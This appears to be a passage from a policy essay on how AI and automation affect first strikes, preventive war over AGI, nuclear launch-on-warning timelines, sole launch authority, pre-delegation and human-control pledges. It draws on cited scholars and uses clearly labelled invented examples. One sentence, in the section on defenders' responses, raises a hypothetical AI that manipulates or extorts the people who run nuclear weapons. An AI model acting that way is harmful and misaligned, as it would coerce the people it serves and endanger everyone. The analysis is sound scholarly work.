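These figures support Payne's view that small arsenals are in more danger than large ones. They also show why a large improvement in tracking might not change a decision to strike. An attacker that raised its chance of destroying each launcher from 95 to 99 per cent would still expect one of 100 to survive. But the figures assume that each launcher's fate is independent of the others. If one sensor network guides every weapon, the strikes may succeed or fail together, which could make both complete success and complete failure more likely than in the table.

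No government could find out in advance whether a disarming strike would work. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that such a strike is a one-off event that nobody can test, unlike running a national air traffic system. An attacker could build models and simulations, but with no real cases to check them against, it would struggle to tell whether its AI's forecasts were better than anyone else's or misleading. Fearon applies this argument even to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability at most mental tasks.

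Submarines pose a different problem for the attacker. Horowitz notes that underwater drones would have to be quiet enough to escape detection and able to stay on station for long periods, yet they are small and have little power. A drone that detects a submarine may also be unable to report it quickly, because seawater blocks most radio signals and sound carries much less data. British and Chinese submarines are easier targets because they have to pass through known narrow passages, but Horowitz thinks that monitoring even these passages would take so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics would also have to improve.

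Horowitz's reply about launchers looks less durable than his reply about submarines. Automation removes the kind of delay that occurs between finding a launcher and hitting it, but faster analysis cannot make seawater transparent to radio. Horowitz says it is unclear whether AI-driven surveillance will undermine either force, and that the use of AI in nuclear systems is at too early a stage for evidence to settle the question.

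Defenders can also respond. In the Perry World House chapter, Fearon suggests responses to several hypothetical threats. If AI could break into nuclear command networks, governments could physically disconnect them from other networks. If AI gave one country an excellent missile defence, a rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into that country in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs. He has no good answer to an AI that could manipulate or extort the people who run the weapons, although he doubts that nuclear weapons would be the biggest worry in that case. Some of these responses would also be dangerous. Nuclear devices hidden in foreign cities would probably make a crisis more tense, and Fearon accepts that if AI weakened existing second-strike forces, the arms race to restore them would carry its own risks.

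Doubts about whether these forces would survive can do harm even if the forces are safe. Horowitz expects that a state losing confidence in its submarines and launchers would feel more pressure to strike first in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues think that unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to launch. An exaggerated claim about AI's ability to find submarines might therefore be destabilising, at least if the submarines' owner believed it.

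### Why a very capable AI might still not win quickly

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, also written for Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Weisiger (2025) concludes that the first country to deploy AGI in its armed forces would gain a real advantage, but a smaller one than people expect. By "first mover" he means the first country to have the technology, not the first to attack. Still, most of his reasons for expecting a smaller gain also count against the idea that a fast and clever opening attack would settle a war.

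Intelligence has limits against an opponent who is trying to be unpredictable. If a defender tosses a coin to choose between two hiding places, even the cleverest attacker will look in the wrong one half the time. Weisiger argues that armies already behave somewhat like this, so even a perfect strategist would lose fairly often. His example is the German conquest of France in 1940. The plan worked, but if French and British generals had understood it sooner and sent troops to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. An AI might have identified the best available plan, but that plan could still have failed. He adds that current AI makes basic errors as well as impressive discoveries, and that an enemy would look for such weaknesses in a military system.

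Good defences also limit what clever planning can achieve. Modern firepower destroys forces that gather in one place, and defenders can spread out, take cover, and give up ground to gain time. A very good simulation might find the route through such a defence with the fewest losses, but the attacker would still suffer heavy losses taking it. Weisiger sees more scope for AI in cyber operations, where it might find weaknesses far better than people do. But he points out that cyberattacks have never disabled an opponent's whole society, although Russia has had strong reasons to try this in Ukraine.

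He concedes that drone swarms operating faster than people can react might overwhelm local defences. But enemies adapt to any weapon that gives one side a large advantage and make it their main target. An army using such systems would lose them at a high rate, and how quickly its factories could replace them would limit how long it could keep attacking. A side that strikes first and uses up its best machines in the opening days therefore needs those days to be decisive.

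Weisiger makes an exception for unequal opponents. He thinks the gap between armed forces that use AI well and those unprepared for modern battle would grow even wider than it was in the Iraq War. The 2026 American strikes on Iran also involved very unequal forces, so a fast opening there is weak evidence of what one would achieve between equals. Weisiger expects AI to strengthen defence between equals in at least one respect, because well-supplied positions that used it would become even harder to approach.

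He argues from reasoning and past wars and offers no measurements. He assumes that nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find, which Payne doubts. He is more persuasive about conventional war. He thinks that pre-emptive and preventive wars over AGI should be unlikely if leaders share his view, and that military AI will be destabilising only if they believe exaggerated claims about it.

### What the war in Ukraine shows

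Ukraine and Russia have used drones and software-assisted targeting on a larger scale than any earlier combatants, and the front has moved slowly for most of the time since 2023. Weisiger cites the war as an example of adaptation. As drones became more important, both sides invested in defences against them, from targeted jamming to simple netting.

Drones can watch attackers and defenders equally well, but attackers have to leave cover and move. This may be why cheap surveillance and precise weapons haven't produced rapid breakthroughs. Mines, artillery and troop shortages have also held the armies back, so drones alone don't explain the slow front. Still, the evidence doesn't fit well with a simple claim that automation favours the attacker.

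The evidence from 2023 is less useful for judging first strikes. By then both armies had been at war for a long time, expected attack every day, and had already spread out their headquarters, ammunition and vehicles. A first strike is most rewarding against forces that haven't yet spread out.

Ukraine's raid on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 was closer to a surprise opening blow, although it came more than three years into the full-scale war. Ukrainian agents smuggled small drones into Russia in trucks, parked the trucks near several air bases, and launched the drones at bombers standing in the open. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about half as many. Even the lower figure would be a serious loss, because Russia no longer produces several of the aircraft types that were hit.

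In the terms of the invented case, the raid succeeded because Ukraine could locate nearly all its targets and because they were still there when the drones arrived. The bases were in known places, and launching from nearby left the Russians almost no warning. Rapid decision-making contributed little; Ukrainian officials said the operation took about a year and a half to prepare. Precise weapons had, however, become cheaper and easier to hide in a lorry.

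The raid is good evidence that a surprise attack, even with cheap drones, can badly damage expensive weapons left in the open. It is weaker evidence for the first-strike claim, because it left Russia's land-based and submarine-launched nuclear missiles intact and Russian forces went on bombing Ukraine. The method may also be harder to repeat, since a defender can inspect trucks, build shelters and move its aircraft. A country that kept its entire retaliatory force on a few open airfields would have far more to fear from such a raid than Russia did, and more reason to attack first.

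### Fear of a rival's future AI

Governments might also go to war over AI that doesn't exist yet. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that states that believe AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else have a reason to attack a rival before it develops AGI, particularly if the rival can't credibly promise not to use it that way.

This is a motive for preventive war, though some writers call it pre-emption. In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage uses "preemptive war" for an attack meant to stop a state from achieving or deploying AI that would be an intolerable future threat. He thinks the danger is greater than with earlier technologies because the balance might change within weeks or months, leaving less time for the diplomacy that eventually stabilized the Cold War.

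A numerical example illustrates the preventive motive. Suppose two states share something worth 1 a year for four years. The winner of a war would get all of it from then on, and fighting would impose a one-time loss of 0.15 on each side. State A has a 50 per cent chance of winning today, so attacking now is worth 4 × 0.5 − 0.15, or 1.85. In a year, its rival's AI will cut that chance to 20 per cent. From then on, A can't count on more than 3 × 0.2 − 0.15, or 0.45, because its rival need only offer what A could get by fighting. Even if the rival gives A everything in the first year, peace is worth only 1.45, so A attacks. If A's chance would fall only to 45 per cent, peace could be worth up to 2.2, and a settlement is possible.

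In this example, A attacks because its position is about to get much worse and its rival can't commit to being generous later, which is the problem of large, rapid shifts in power that Powell described. That reason doesn't depend on who shoots first. Automated targeting would matter only indirectly, by making A's attack more likely to work or by reducing A's losses.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that leaders who feared a rival would gain a monopoly on overwhelming power might turn to sabotage or attacks on the data centres on which AI depends. They cite two precedents from the nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so the precedents are better evidence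 that fear of a rising rival leads to proposals for war than that it leads to war.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that AI would be different. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme. The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. They also worry that an AI race would make a crisis more likely to end in war if it were over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

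The fullest assessment comes from Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of the research organisation RAND. Their paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the conditions that increase or reduce pressure for such an attack. In a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they considered three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They found an attack more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one, which suggests that the country already ahead would be the more likely attacker. Nobody has observed the technology's effects, so these judgements are more useful as a guide to the relevant conditions than as estimates.

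The remedies also differ from those for pre-emption. A government that fears an imminent attack needs better warning and forces that will survive, while one that fears domination in a few years needs assurance about how its rival will behave once it is stronger. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could offer this assurance, from public commitments to technical limits on what its AI systems can do. They concede that today's promises may count for little once one side has far more power. But a rival would probably be uncertain whether AI can bring such dominance, whether the United States is about to achieve it, and whether the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Given that doubt, modest reassurance might be enough to persuade the rival to wait rather than attack.

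A government considering preventive war has months or years to consult its staff, gather intelligence and try diplomacy. It no longer has that time if its rival learns of the plan. A country that expects an attack on its data centres within days has a motive to strike first, since it can't disperse them quickly enough to protect them.

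## Short warning of nuclear attack and who may order the reply

Missile silos, like data centres, can't disperse. Since about 1960, governments with silos have had only minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of attack. By then the Soviet Union and the United States were deploying missiles that could reach each other's territory in half an hour. Nuclear warning is the longest-running case of leaders having to decide within a time limit set by the speed of machines. It is good evidence of how such a limit affects the temptation to fire and who gets to decide, though no leader has had to respond to a real nuclear missile attack.

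### Where the minutes go

A missile launched from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, and one from a submarine near the American coast might take half that. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists study, describes the American response step by step. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, by Bruce Blair, estimates how much time the president would have. Blair was an authority on the system and also a critic of it, who co-founded Global Zero, a movement to eliminate nuclear weapons. The figure for the warning team comes from Ideastream Public Media (2017).

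| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines | Almost at once |
| A warning team in Colorado judges whether the alarm is real | 3 minutes |
| Ground radars pick up long-range missiles | About 10 minutes after launch |
| The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the options | As little as 30 seconds |
| The president decides | Less than 10 minutes; 6 or less in some cases, according to Blair |
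| The Pentagon sends the order | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Missiles leave their silos | As little as 2 minutes after crews receive the order |
| Missiles leave submarines | About 15 minutes after the order |

Some of these steps overlap, so the total time is less than their sum. But sending the order and launching the silo missiles would take three or four minutes. If a submarine's missile were due to land after 15 minutes, the president would have to decide by about the eleventh minute. Radar might confirm the attack only a minute before that, although it may detect a nearby launch sooner.

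These figures describe the worst case. The Congressional Research Service notes that a president might have more time if a nuclear war grew out of fighting in Europe or began with a limited attack. The deadline is also partly a choice, since no one has to reply within 30 minutes just because a missile's flight takes that long.

### Launching before the warheads land

The argument for launch on warning is that a country could otherwise lose its weapons before using them. The United States has up to 400 missiles in silos whose positions Russia knows, and an attack could destroy most of them if the president waits. But the president can't call the missiles back after launching them.

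Submarines weaken this argument. By Blair's count, the two American submarines typically on launch-ready patrol in the Pacific could fire about 200 warheads, and their crews can wait months for orders. A president who waited could still retaliate if he or a successor survived and could reach the submarines. Blair thought the command network was acutely vulnerable, which helps explain why submarines haven't ended the pressure to launch quickly.

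General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, said that official policy assumed the United States could absorb a first wave of attacks, but the military never accepted this in practice. Blair quotes him describing a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair called this pressure "jamming" the president. He wrote in 2018 that exercises still featured it, although President Obama had told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning.

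The Congressional Research Service also reports the reply from the system's defenders, who say that prompt launch is only an option. They argue that the president can wait for better information, that his advisers would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous signs for an all-out attack, and that having both choices strengthens deterrence. But deterrence depends on what an enemy believes beforehand. A government could benefit from an enemy's belief that it might launch promptly while intending to wait, which would reduce the risk of launching by mistake, though exercises that rehearse a quick launch make waiting less likely.

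The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* points out that waiting for the attack to land gives leaders more time and makes retaliation for a false alarm less likely. If the alarm is real, leaders who wait will be certain only after a nuclear weapon has exploded in their own country.

### How much an alarm proves

Suppose that, before the sensors report anything, the chance that an attack is under way is 0.1 per cent. The sensors detect 99 per cent of real attacks and raise a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time when there is no attack. These figures are invented.

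In a million such situations, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensors would detect 990 of them. In the other 999,000, they would raise 999 false alarms. Only about half of the 1,989 alarms would therefore be real, even though the sensors are very accurate.

If a second, independent check also detected 99 per cent of real attacks but gave false alarms 1 per cent of the time, it would confirm 980 of the 990 real alarms and only 10 of the 999 false ones. A confirmed alarm would then be real about 99 per cent of the time.

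A president who launched on the first alarm would start a nuclear war by mistake 999 times in a million. One who waited for the second check would do so ten times, but the check would also wrongly dismiss ten real attacks, and he could respond to those only after they landed. A few extra minutes are as valuable as the second check they allow.

The answer also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand:

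| Chance of attack before the alarm | After the first alarm | If the second check confirms it | If the second check finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1% | 49% | 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 99.99% | 53% |

In quiet times, there is still about a 50% chance of a mistake after two alarms. In a severe crisis, a leader who already puts the chance of attack at one in ten will believe the first alarm, and will still think an attack is more likely than not if a second check finds no sign of one. This is one way the fear Schelling described could make a government respond to weaker evidence.

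The second check helps this much only if it is independent of the first. According to Knight-Boyle, the American system compares sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and ground radars. If the second sensor repeated half of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because of shared software or a cyberattack, only about two-thirds of confirmed alarms would be real.

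The result of an independent check also has to arrive in time. In 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned residents of an incoming missile. The military had detected no missile, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a text message correcting the error, longer than a missile would take to arrive from Russia.

Knight-Boyle points out that even a perfect second sensor couldn't tell a nuclear warhead from a conventional one on a missile that can carry either. Even with such a sensor, officers may not be able to predict the targets of hypersonic gliders, which can change course in flight.

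An alarm that is 99 per cent likely to be real may still not justify launching. If launching on a false alarm would cause a loss of 100 units, and waiting through a real attack would add 5 units to a country's losses, Schelling's rule favours launching only when the alarm is at least 95 per cent likely to be real. If submarines could still retaliate and waiting would add only 0.5 units, the threshold rises to 99.5 per cent, and confirmation by both sensors is no longer enough to justify launching.

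### Petrov's alarm

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Sunlight reflected off clouds had registered on the satellites' sensors as the heat of missile engines.

Petrov later explained that he didn't expect the United States to start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and that ground radars hadn't confirmed the launch. The number of missiles gave him a second check on the alarm. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, while most false alarms would show that few, the chance that the alarm was real would fall from 50 per cent to 1 or 2 per cent.

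Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may be too strong, because Petrov had no authority to launch, and his superiors and the Soviet leadership would still have had to believe the report. But they might have been readier than usual to believe it, because relations with the United States were so bad and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

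*AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, draws a more cautious lesson from this alarm and from one in 1995, when Russian leaders had to judge whether a rocket launched from Norway was a threat. It argues that in both cases the warning alone didn't establish what the signal meant, and that time to reassess mattered.

### Why one person decides

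In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. He may ask for advice, but he needs nobody's consent, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. The defence secretary doesn't have to confirm the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not the chain of command. Officers must refuse an illegal order, although the Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

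Presidential control of American nuclear weapons predates the problem of short warning. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, General George Marshall wrote that nobody was to drop a third bomb on Japan "without express authority from the President". In 1948 President Truman said he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to use an atomic bomb, and the National Security Council made presidential control official policy that September. The Soviet Union had no atomic bomb yet, and in the late 1940s American bomber commanders planned on needing 40 to 45 days to go to war.

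Truman took control of nuclear weapons to prevent their unnecessary use. Later governments defended the same power as a way to respond quickly. Wellerstein (2020) finds that almost every nuclear-armed state appears to leave the decision to a single leader. Britain, for example, keeps its nuclear weapons on submarines and has little need to launch on warning, yet the decision belongs to the prime minister. The wish for political control therefore explains sole authority at least as well as the need for speed does.

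Short warning has had a clearer effect on how much advice the president gets. Blair reported that in exercises and real incidents over the previous decade, the alert often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined the call, leaving only the president and the head of Strategic Command. Promises to consult allies also depend on the time available. In 1962 the United States and Britain told their NATO allies they would consult them on nuclear use "if time permits". But Truman had already refused to let allies limit his freedom to act, so lack of time wasn't the only reason for such clauses.

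Much of the staff work takes place beforehand. Planners choose targets and match weapons to them, lawyers review the options, and the president carries the results in a book of prepared plans. Officers can draw up a small new strike fairly quickly, but not one that needs hundreds of weapons for new objectives.

Alerting the president earlier gives him more time but worse evidence. Blair wrote that during the Cold War even the most serious false alarms never reached the president. He wrote that more recently, because missile launches around the world had increased, officers had several times notified presidents of possible threats that were still ambiguous. Presidents therefore had to judge these threats when subordinates had done less of the checking.

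When the president raises nuclear use with no attack on the way, he has time for advice. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers would ask why they were having the conversation and bring in others. The president still wouldn't need their agreement.

### Authority handed out in advance

Short warning also led presidents to delegate authority to use nuclear weapons. In February 1956 President Eisenhower suggested to the National Security Council that a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack would use every weapon he had. That April, he authorised air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In 1959 he approved instructions that let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they couldn't reach the president or had no time to try. Knight-Boyle attributes this to the near absence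 of early warning and to poor communications between the president and the forces.

Eisenhower limited pre-delegation to major attacks because he worried about giving commanders too much freedom. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, warned that even with these limits, a subordinate who faced a substantial Russian military action and couldn't reach the president could start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

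From 1957 to 1968, standing orders codenamed Furtherance called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even if China had taken no part in the attack. President Johnson changed the orders in 1968, partly to rule out a nuclear reply to a conventional attack.

The last formal pre-delegation appears to have ended in 1992, and the Pentagon finished fitting submarine missiles with coded locks in 1997. Kehler says governments gradually concluded that the risks of pre-delegation outweighed its benefits. Better warning and communications also made it easier to take back the delegated authority. Fear of sudden attack, which had encouraged pre-delegation when communications were poor, encouraged central control once they improved.

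The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand". According to Horowitz, most accounts agree that if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it would alert the General Staff and wait for a response. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order to strike. Researchers dispute how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

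Rendall and colleagues cite Perimeter as a precedent for automating launch decisions. But in most accounts people remained involved, and the machine automated the transfer of launch authority. The system's effect on crisis stability is unclear. Leaders who trusted it had less reason to launch on warning, because they could expect retaliation even if they died. But a fault could have given local commanders launch authority when no attack had taken place.

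### Weapons that always work and never misfire

Peter Feaver, a political scientist and former National Security Council official, calls the underlying problem the always/never dilemma, which he describes most fully in his 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians*. A government wants nuclear weapons that always work when its leader gives the order and never work otherwise. Measures that serve one aim often harm the other. A coded lock stops a rogue officer from launching, but it also stops a loyal one if everybody who knows the code is dead. Pre-delegation, in which the leader authorizes officers in advance to launch, lets the loyal officer respond but again leaves a rogue officer able to launch.

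The launch rules for American silo missiles are a compromise between the two aims. Five crews are responsible for each squadron of 50 missiles, and two crews are enough to launch them. To see why requiring two might be sensible, suppose each crew has a 90 per cent chance of surviving and obeying a genuine order, and a 0.1 per cent chance of trying to launch without one. If the crews act independently, the results are as follows.

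| Crews needed to launch | Chance that a genuine order succeeds | Chance of a launch without an order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 0.5% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 0.001% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | Almost zero |

The real crews also need codes from headquarters, so the actual chance of an unauthorised launch should be much lower. In this example, requiring a second crew makes an unauthorised launch about 500 times less likely and only slightly reduces reliability.

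Launch crews can vote in seconds, but other safeguards take longer, such as checking a second sensor, calling an absent adviser or getting a lawyer's review. As the time to decide shrinks, a government that insists on replying before impact has to cut the slower safeguards first, while one that can wait until after impact can keep them all.

### Whether AI takes time away or gives it back

Horowitz describes how AI could affect nuclear decisions even if no government used it in its nuclear forces. If AI speeds up conventional war, a government may fear losing so quickly that it has no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might then adopt launch on warning or delegate launch authority in advance. The pressure would be greater if conventional and nuclear forces shared a command network, because a conventional attack could also put the nuclear forces at risk.

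He also describes how software could instead give leaders more time to think, by recognising a missile launch sooner. If it cut the warning team's assessment from three minutes to 30 seconds, a president who would have had six minutes could have eight and a half. Since nuclear-armed states already plan for conventional defeats, a faster conventional war might change those plans less than people fear.

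The time saved is useful only if the software is about as reliable as the people it helps. There is no large record of nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train the software on simulated ones. If the software doubled the false-alarm rate in the main example, from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the first alarm would be real only a third of the time. Software that merged satellite and radar data into one assessment could also make the two sources less independent.

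People could add to these errors. Horowitz warns that automation bias, or too much trust in a machine's judgement, could make an officer in Petrov's position less likely to question an alarm. He expects the greatest danger when enthusiasm has led armed forces to adopt a system before fixing its faults. Later, accidents might make officers trust a good system too little, and they could ignore it when it correctly identifies an alarm as false.

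Faster detection may also reveal little about what an enemy intends. In the RSIS commentary's example, Taiwan could observe the aircraft and ships in China's May 2024 exercises around the island, but their movements were consistent with political signalling, coercion or preparation for war. Leaders usually need less certainty to take a precaution than to reach a conclusion, so they might raise readiness while still unsure. The other side might then interpret this as preparation for an attack. The commentary suggests asking whether a response is visible and reversible before ordering it.

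The optimistic view therefore looks stronger for spotting missiles than for judging intentions. It also depends on governments using the saved minutes to check the warning, but a government that fears losing its silos might launch sooner instead.

### Confidence in being able to retaliate

Horowitz's main thesis is that the more confident a government is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less likely it is to use AI for automation that allows escalation at machine speed. If its submarines could still retaliate a week later, it gains little by saving three minutes, but a government that fears losing its whole second-strike force in the first hour may accept a faster system that is more likely to cause an accident.

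He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted to automate than countries with safer forces. Autocratic leaders might also want automation because it would let them depend less on soldiers they don't trust.

Russia doesn't fit this thesis well. It has a large nuclear arsenal but has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, including Poseidon, an underwater drone. Horowitz attributes this to Russia seeing itself as weaker than the United States in conventional forces and so relying more on nuclear weapons. This is plausible, but it means that confidence in a second-strike force isn't enough to predict what a government will do.

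The United States also complicates Horowitz's thesis, because it has had missile submarines since 1960 yet kept the option of launching quickly. Blair's concern about the command network suggests adding to the thesis that a government needs confidence that its leaders and communications will survive, as well as its weapons. The thesis is still only a prediction. If it is right, better tools for finding submarines and mobile launchers could lead a frightened government to automate more.

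### Systems that react to each other

Automated warning and response systems on two sides could also trigger each other. Suppose country B sends up 10 extra aircraft for an exercise. Country A's software responds by sending up a fixed number of aircraft for each extra one it detects, and B's software does the same.

If each side sends 0.8 aircraft for every one it sees, the build-up slows and stops at about 28 aircraft for B and 22 for A. If each side sends 1.1, the number grows by 21 per cent with every full exchange and is nearly seven times as large after ten. Which of these happens depends on how strongly each side reacts, but speed determines how long anyone has to notice. Ten exchanges take ten days if officials spend a day on each, and 50 minutes if software spends five minutes on each.

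No one has publicly documented such a spiral between two armed forces. It would require software that could move forces or raise alert levels without approval, or officers who approved all of its recommendations within seconds. The spiral could also make a false alarm of nuclear attack more convincing, because higher alert levels would already have made each side think an attack was more likely.

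Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Governments would tell each other about deployments and share information after accidents. He expects this to work best in peacetime, partly because an outsider can't see how much autonomy a system has.

India and Pakistan would have even less time to stop such a spiral. Their capitals are about 700 kilometres apart, and a simple ballistic calculation suggests a missile would cover that distance in a little over six minutes. The first assessment in the American procedure would take half that time. Launch on warning is barely practical with so little time, so a government that fears a disarming attack has more reason to hide its weapons, disperse them early or delegate launch authority in advance.

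In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. By Pakistan's account, it was in Pakistani airspace for less than four minutes. Pakistan didn't retaliate, and India later acknowledged the mistake. This shows that a nuclear-armed government can hold back after a real missile has landed. But it happened in peacetime, when a surprise attack seemed unlikely, so it is weaker evidence of what Pakistan would do in a crisis.

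### Promises to keep people in control

By July 2026, seven nuclear-armed states had made some commitment to human control of nuclear weapons or expressed support for it, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. It lists no statement from Israel or North Korea.

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | In May 2026, promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and carrying out the president's decisions |
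| Russia | In its 2026 report to a nuclear treaty conference, said human involvement and judgement play a decisive role |
| China | In November 2025, said people must take ultimate responsibility and keep the relevant weapons under human control |
| United Kingdom | In June 2022, promised human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times |
| France | In August 2022, promised human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out nuclear decisions |
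| India | In February 2026, said decisions about nuclear weapons will remain under human control |
| Pakistan | In a statement to the United Nations, supported meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons |

The American and French promises cover actions critical to informing a decision, which could include warning and analysis. India's covers decisions about nuclear weapons but could allow software to produce nearly all the evidence behind them. The states haven't agreed on definitions or limits, and the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on implementing or enforcing the principle. Russia objects to the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements because it has no clear legal definition. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about national positions or the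 main terms.

Under the American military's definition, a human is in the loop if a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise its targets. A human "on the loop" can stop an automated action, but the system doesn't have to wait for approval. Neither definition includes a minimum time for the decision or a requirement for independent evidence. A president with six minutes and one computer-generated assessment would still be in the loop. Even Perimeter, as most accounts describe it, might satisfy a promise that people make the final decision to launch.

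The promise would still be worth having because keeping it would rule out a fully automatic launch. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep it, especially a weaker state that was losing ground. Horowitz, who favours an agreement on human control, expects the same difficulty. Governments that fear losing their leaders or weapons in the first minutes of a war have the strongest motive to automate retaliation, so they may be the least willing to sign.

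## Whether speed moves decisions up to leaders or down to commanders and machines

Almost every government reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for one person, however little time that person has. For most other uses of force, several people could decide, from the head of government down to the officer on the spot, and automation affects which of them can do so in time. It carries reports up and orders down faster, which helps a distant leader decide, but it also shortens the time available, which favours whoever is nearest.

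### Who can decide in time

Suppose a field commander sees signs that enemy missile launchers are preparing to fire, and has 60 minutes to stop them. A report takes 40 minutes to reach the head of government, who needs 20 minutes to decide, and the order takes 10 minutes to come back. That makes 70 minutes, so the field commander has to decide. Proper staff advice to the leader would add 25 minutes. The table shows how this changes with automation. All the figures are invented.

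| Case | Reporting and ordering | Leader decides alone | Leader decides with staff advice | Window | Who can act in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 50 min | 70 min | 95 min | 60 min | Local commander |
| Faster communications, same window | 2 min | 22 min | 47 min | 60 min | Leader, with advice |
| Faster communications, shorter window | 2 min | 22 min | 47 min | 30 min | Leader, without advice |
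| The same, but software cuts staff work to 5 minutes | 2 min | 22 min | 27 min | 30 min | Leader, with advice |
| Very short window | 2 min | 22 min | 47 min | 5 min | Only a commander or machine with advance authority |
| Shorter window, but the enemy jams communications | 50 min | 70 min | 95 min | 30 min | Local commander |

The central-control claim describes the situation in the third row, where the window is long enough for the leader to hear the report, decide and send the order, but too short to get advice as well. This happens when the window is between 22 and 47 minutes with faster communications, compared with between 70 and 95 minutes before automation.

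Both ranges are 25 minutes wide, because that is how long the advice takes. Faster communications therefore move the range of crises in which a leader has to decide alone, without widening it. Whether leaders skip advice more often depends on how many crises have windows of about half an hour. Faster staff work narrows the range, to between 22 and 27 minutes in the fourth row.

The table shows only who could decide, not who will. In the third row, the local commander also has 30 minutes and might use them to consult his own staff. The leader takes over only if he wants to. Where the leader is too slow, the local commander needs authority to act, and if the leader has kept all of it, nobody acts in time. Eisenhower dealt with this by delegating authority in advance.

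A leader who has time to make one decision may not have time to make many. A leader who spent 20 minutes on each decision and never slept could make 72 a day, but American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of Epic Fury. In a large campaign, central control can therefore cover only the few decisions that the leader thinks matter most.

### What strategists expect

In *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command*, a short 2015 article, Payne expected the fastest decisions to move downwards. Satellites and remote sensors had let senior commanders, lawyers and politicians watch small actions from far away. He thought autonomous weapons would reverse this because they act too quickly for anyone senior to control. Asking a superior slows the machine down, can distort the message, and gives the enemy a link to attack. Commanders could still insist on approving each action, and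 Payne thought they sometimes should, since losing a robot is better than killing the wrong people. But he considered pausing a poor strategy against an enemy whose machines don't wait.

The local decision-maker in this account is a machine, so junior officers don't gain the authority that generals lose. People set the machine's goals beforehand, and Payne sees this as the weak point because governments often find out what they want, and how hard they will fight for it, only after the fighting starts.

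By 2018 Payne also expected software to help leaders, as an "oracle" that would test their assumptions and find an enemy's weaknesses. He thought AI would flatten military hierarchies too, because armies would have fewer soldiers to control and motivate. If all of this is right, machines will make the decisions that take seconds, leaders will have better tools for those that take days, and the ranks in between will have the least obvious role.

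Other writers expect control to move up to headquarters. Defense One (2017) claimed that every improvement in information technology had led to more centralised and direct control, in business as well as in war. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article on mission command, warns that a seemingly complete picture of the battlefield may tempt senior officers to manage every small action centrally. It cites a French Army finding that some centralising digital tools can slow or discourage subordinates.

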